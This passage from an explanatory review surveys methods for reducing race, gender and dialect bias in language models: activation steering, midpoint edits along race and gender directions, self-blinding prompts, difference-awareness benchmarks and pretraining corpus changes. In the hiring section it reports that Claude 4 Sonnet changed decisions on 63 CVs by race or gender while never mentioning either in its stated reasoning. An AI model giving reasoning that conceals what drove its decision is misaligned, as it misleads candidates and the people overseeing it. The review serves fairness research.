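where w is larger for more important layers and β sets the overall strength. In the table, the overall preference for SAE is how much more probable the model finds SAE continuations than AAE ones, on a log scale and across both kinds of opening.

| Model | Chooses AAE after an AAE opening, before | After steering | Change in overall preference for SAE | Change in perplexity of SAE text |
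|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3% | 58.3% | −20% | +4.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6% | 56.9% | −15% | +19.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 29.5% | 50.1% | −13% | +2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8% | 66.2% | −12% | +0.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 61.0% | −7% | +0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | −21% | +1.3% |

The models' choices changed considerably, but at least 79% of the underlying preference for SAE remained. Fine-tuning on continuations in the matching dialect made the models choose AAE more often, but only by 6 to 12 points. The steering had only small side effects in most models. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points, and after an SAE opening the models chose the SAE continuation almost as often as before. At the highest steering strength, however, Phi-4's rate of choosing SAE after an SAE opening fell from 89% to 68%.

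Three native AAE speakers on the research team also compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%. They flagged 35% of the original continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5% of the steered ones.

This method keeps the model's inference about dialect and pushes its activations further towards AAE. That makes sense for letting people's writing keep its own voice, but it might be the wrong approach to stereotypes. If a model associates AAE with laziness, moving its activations towards AAE could strengthen that association. The steered models labelled the sentiment of AAE and SAE tweets more consistently, by 4 to 14 percentage points, but the researchers did not test the models' judgements of character or the quality of their advice.

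### Editing race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, moved activations to a neutral point instead of towards one group. They first tested a simpler method, instructing the model not to discriminate. This kept racial gaps below 2 percentage points in four open models when the prompt contained little besides a CV. The gaps returned when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the advantage for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points.

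GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no about candidates for jobs at Meta. Across the study, every gap favoured Black or female candidates. The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

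To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks calculated a direction u for race from the difference between average activations for White and Black people in short invented scenarios. They did the same for gender. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. For any activation v, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose one group's activations average 3 along u and the other's average 1. The edit sets every activation's component along u to the midpoint, 2, whether it was 3.4 or 0.5, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Setting the component to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

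Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token at every layer. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) gives a reason to edit many layers, at least for race. The study replaced activations while a model wrote patient descriptions. Changing one layer affected the patient's gender more than race, and changing several layers at once worked better for race.

In the hiring task, the edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the only cue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly White college. The directions came from invented scenarios and the tests used real CVs, so the method generalized beyond the data used to build it. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose edits roughly halved racial bias but transferred poorly to differently worded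 prompts.

It is less clear whether the edited models still infer race. They may represent it along other directions. The stated aim was to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not necessarily to erase the concepts. Training a new probe on the edited activations would show how much information about race remains.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this rise seems too large for that explanation. Even with gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would increase the average by only 12 points, less than the observed 13.5. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more likely to accept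 candidates regardless of their race or gender.

The study did not cover dialect, but researchers could apply the same method to it using the direction from the steering experiment. They would set each activation to the midpoint between AAE and SAE along that direction, then repeat the matched guise tests.

### Hiding the group or asking the model to ignore it

Removing the cue from the prompt is a simpler way to prevent an inference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested this on CVs in Japanese. Five models favoured women, and all five still did when told to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the bias.

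Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, examined why instructions fall short. They gave Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The answer without those details is what the model would decide without knowing them. The table gives the average distance from that answer, in log odds of "yes".

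| Instruction when race and gender are present | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only a version with them removed, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from the decisions they made without seeing race or gender. Yet after the last instruction, neither race nor gender had a significant effect on the answers. Both models would have passed a test that compared groups, even though seeing the demographic information still changed their decisions. Equal results for two groups are therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using that information.

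Christian and Mazor also let the models send a rewritten question to a fresh copy of themselves. If the rewritten question leaves out race and gender, those details cannot affect the copy's answer. However, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the questions it sent when told to ignore race and gender or to answer without them.

Dialect is harder to hide because it runs through the whole message. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* mentions a system by Klisura and colleagues that translates African American English (AAE) into Standard American English before a model answers, and criticizes it for erasing the dialect. Translation would prevent the answering model from inferring anything from AAE grammar, but any translation error would carry over into the answer. The subject of the message could still reveal the writer's background.

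### When a model needs to know

The fair or correct answer to a question sometimes depends on which group it concerns. To test whether models recognise such cases, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. For example, an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They also reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

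Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular earlier benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. Prompts that told models to be unbiased made them worse at recognising relevant differences in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, with such a prompt, that neither gender was. Some of the questions depend on contested values, such as whether employers should practise affirmative action, but the prompts also lowered scores on questions of fact.

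Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer the question. This two-step method had the best score for recognising relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, compared with four one-step methods. In support of their explanation, they found neurons associated with recognising differences and others associated with equal treatment. Switching off the first group lowered the score for recognising differences by 17% on average.

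The score is seriously limited because it covers only questions where groups should be treated differently. A model that singled out a group every time could get a perfect score by choosing the right group on those questions, yet be wrong on every question that called for equal treatment. Wang, Phan and colleagues found that prompts encouraging models to notice differences caused this kind of error. The 28 wins therefore show that models can use what they know about groups, but not that they can tell when to use it.

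A user who asks which painkiller to take may need a different answer if she is pregnant, and a model that could not represent sex might give her the standard one. Wang, Phan and colleagues did not include medical questions, but they cite Zink and colleagues, who found that medical models that ignore group differences can be worse at correcting racial disparities. Reduced awareness of race can also backfire outside medicine. Sun and colleagues found that when Llama 3 stopped treating "black" as racial, it paired the word more often with negative words. The edit that Karvonen and Marks tested suits hiring because race and gender should play no part in the decision. A general-purpose chatbot would need to apply such an edit selectively.

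A model also needs to recognise a dialect to understand it. A model that could not represent AAE might read the first tenant's habitual "be cutting" as a mistake for "is cutting" and give advice about a single incident, even though repeated heating cuts could affect the tenant's rights. For dialect, then, it is usually better to keep the inference but stop it from affecting how the model judges the writer or how well it helps them. This is harder to verify than complete removal, because a probe would still find the dialect in the activations.

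### Changing the corpus instead

All these methods act after a model has learned its associations. The pronoun experiments showed that changing pretraining text can weaken gender stereotypes as they form, but they required retraining the model and knowing which text to change.

Other results from Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that such changes can be precise. When they removed documents to stop OLMo 2 from learning certain facts, its accuracy on other facts hardly changed. When they instead added text to an earlier part of training, by moving up documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, the model learned more of those facts early. A developer might therefore weaken a stereotype by adding text that contradicts it, without finding every page that supports it.

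Finding the relevant pages is hard even for plain facts. Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find documents related to science exam questions, then replaced those documents and retrained the model. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% with keyword search and to 59.4% with neural search. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25%, so both searches missed text that the model was learning from.

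Covert stereotypes would be harder to trace because the text models learn them from, such as songs and parodies, may never name the group. The corpus contains little African American English (AAE), and removing all such text would remove much of it, which could leave models worse at understanding AAE.

Adding text that AAE speakers wrote in the dialect about law, medicine and other everyday subjects would avoid that problem. This text could make the dialect more familiar to the model and link it with a wider range of people. Preference tuning on AAE translations did not remove the covert pattern, but that training came after the model had learned the associations, so the result is weak evidence about how authentic AAE would affect the model during pretraining.
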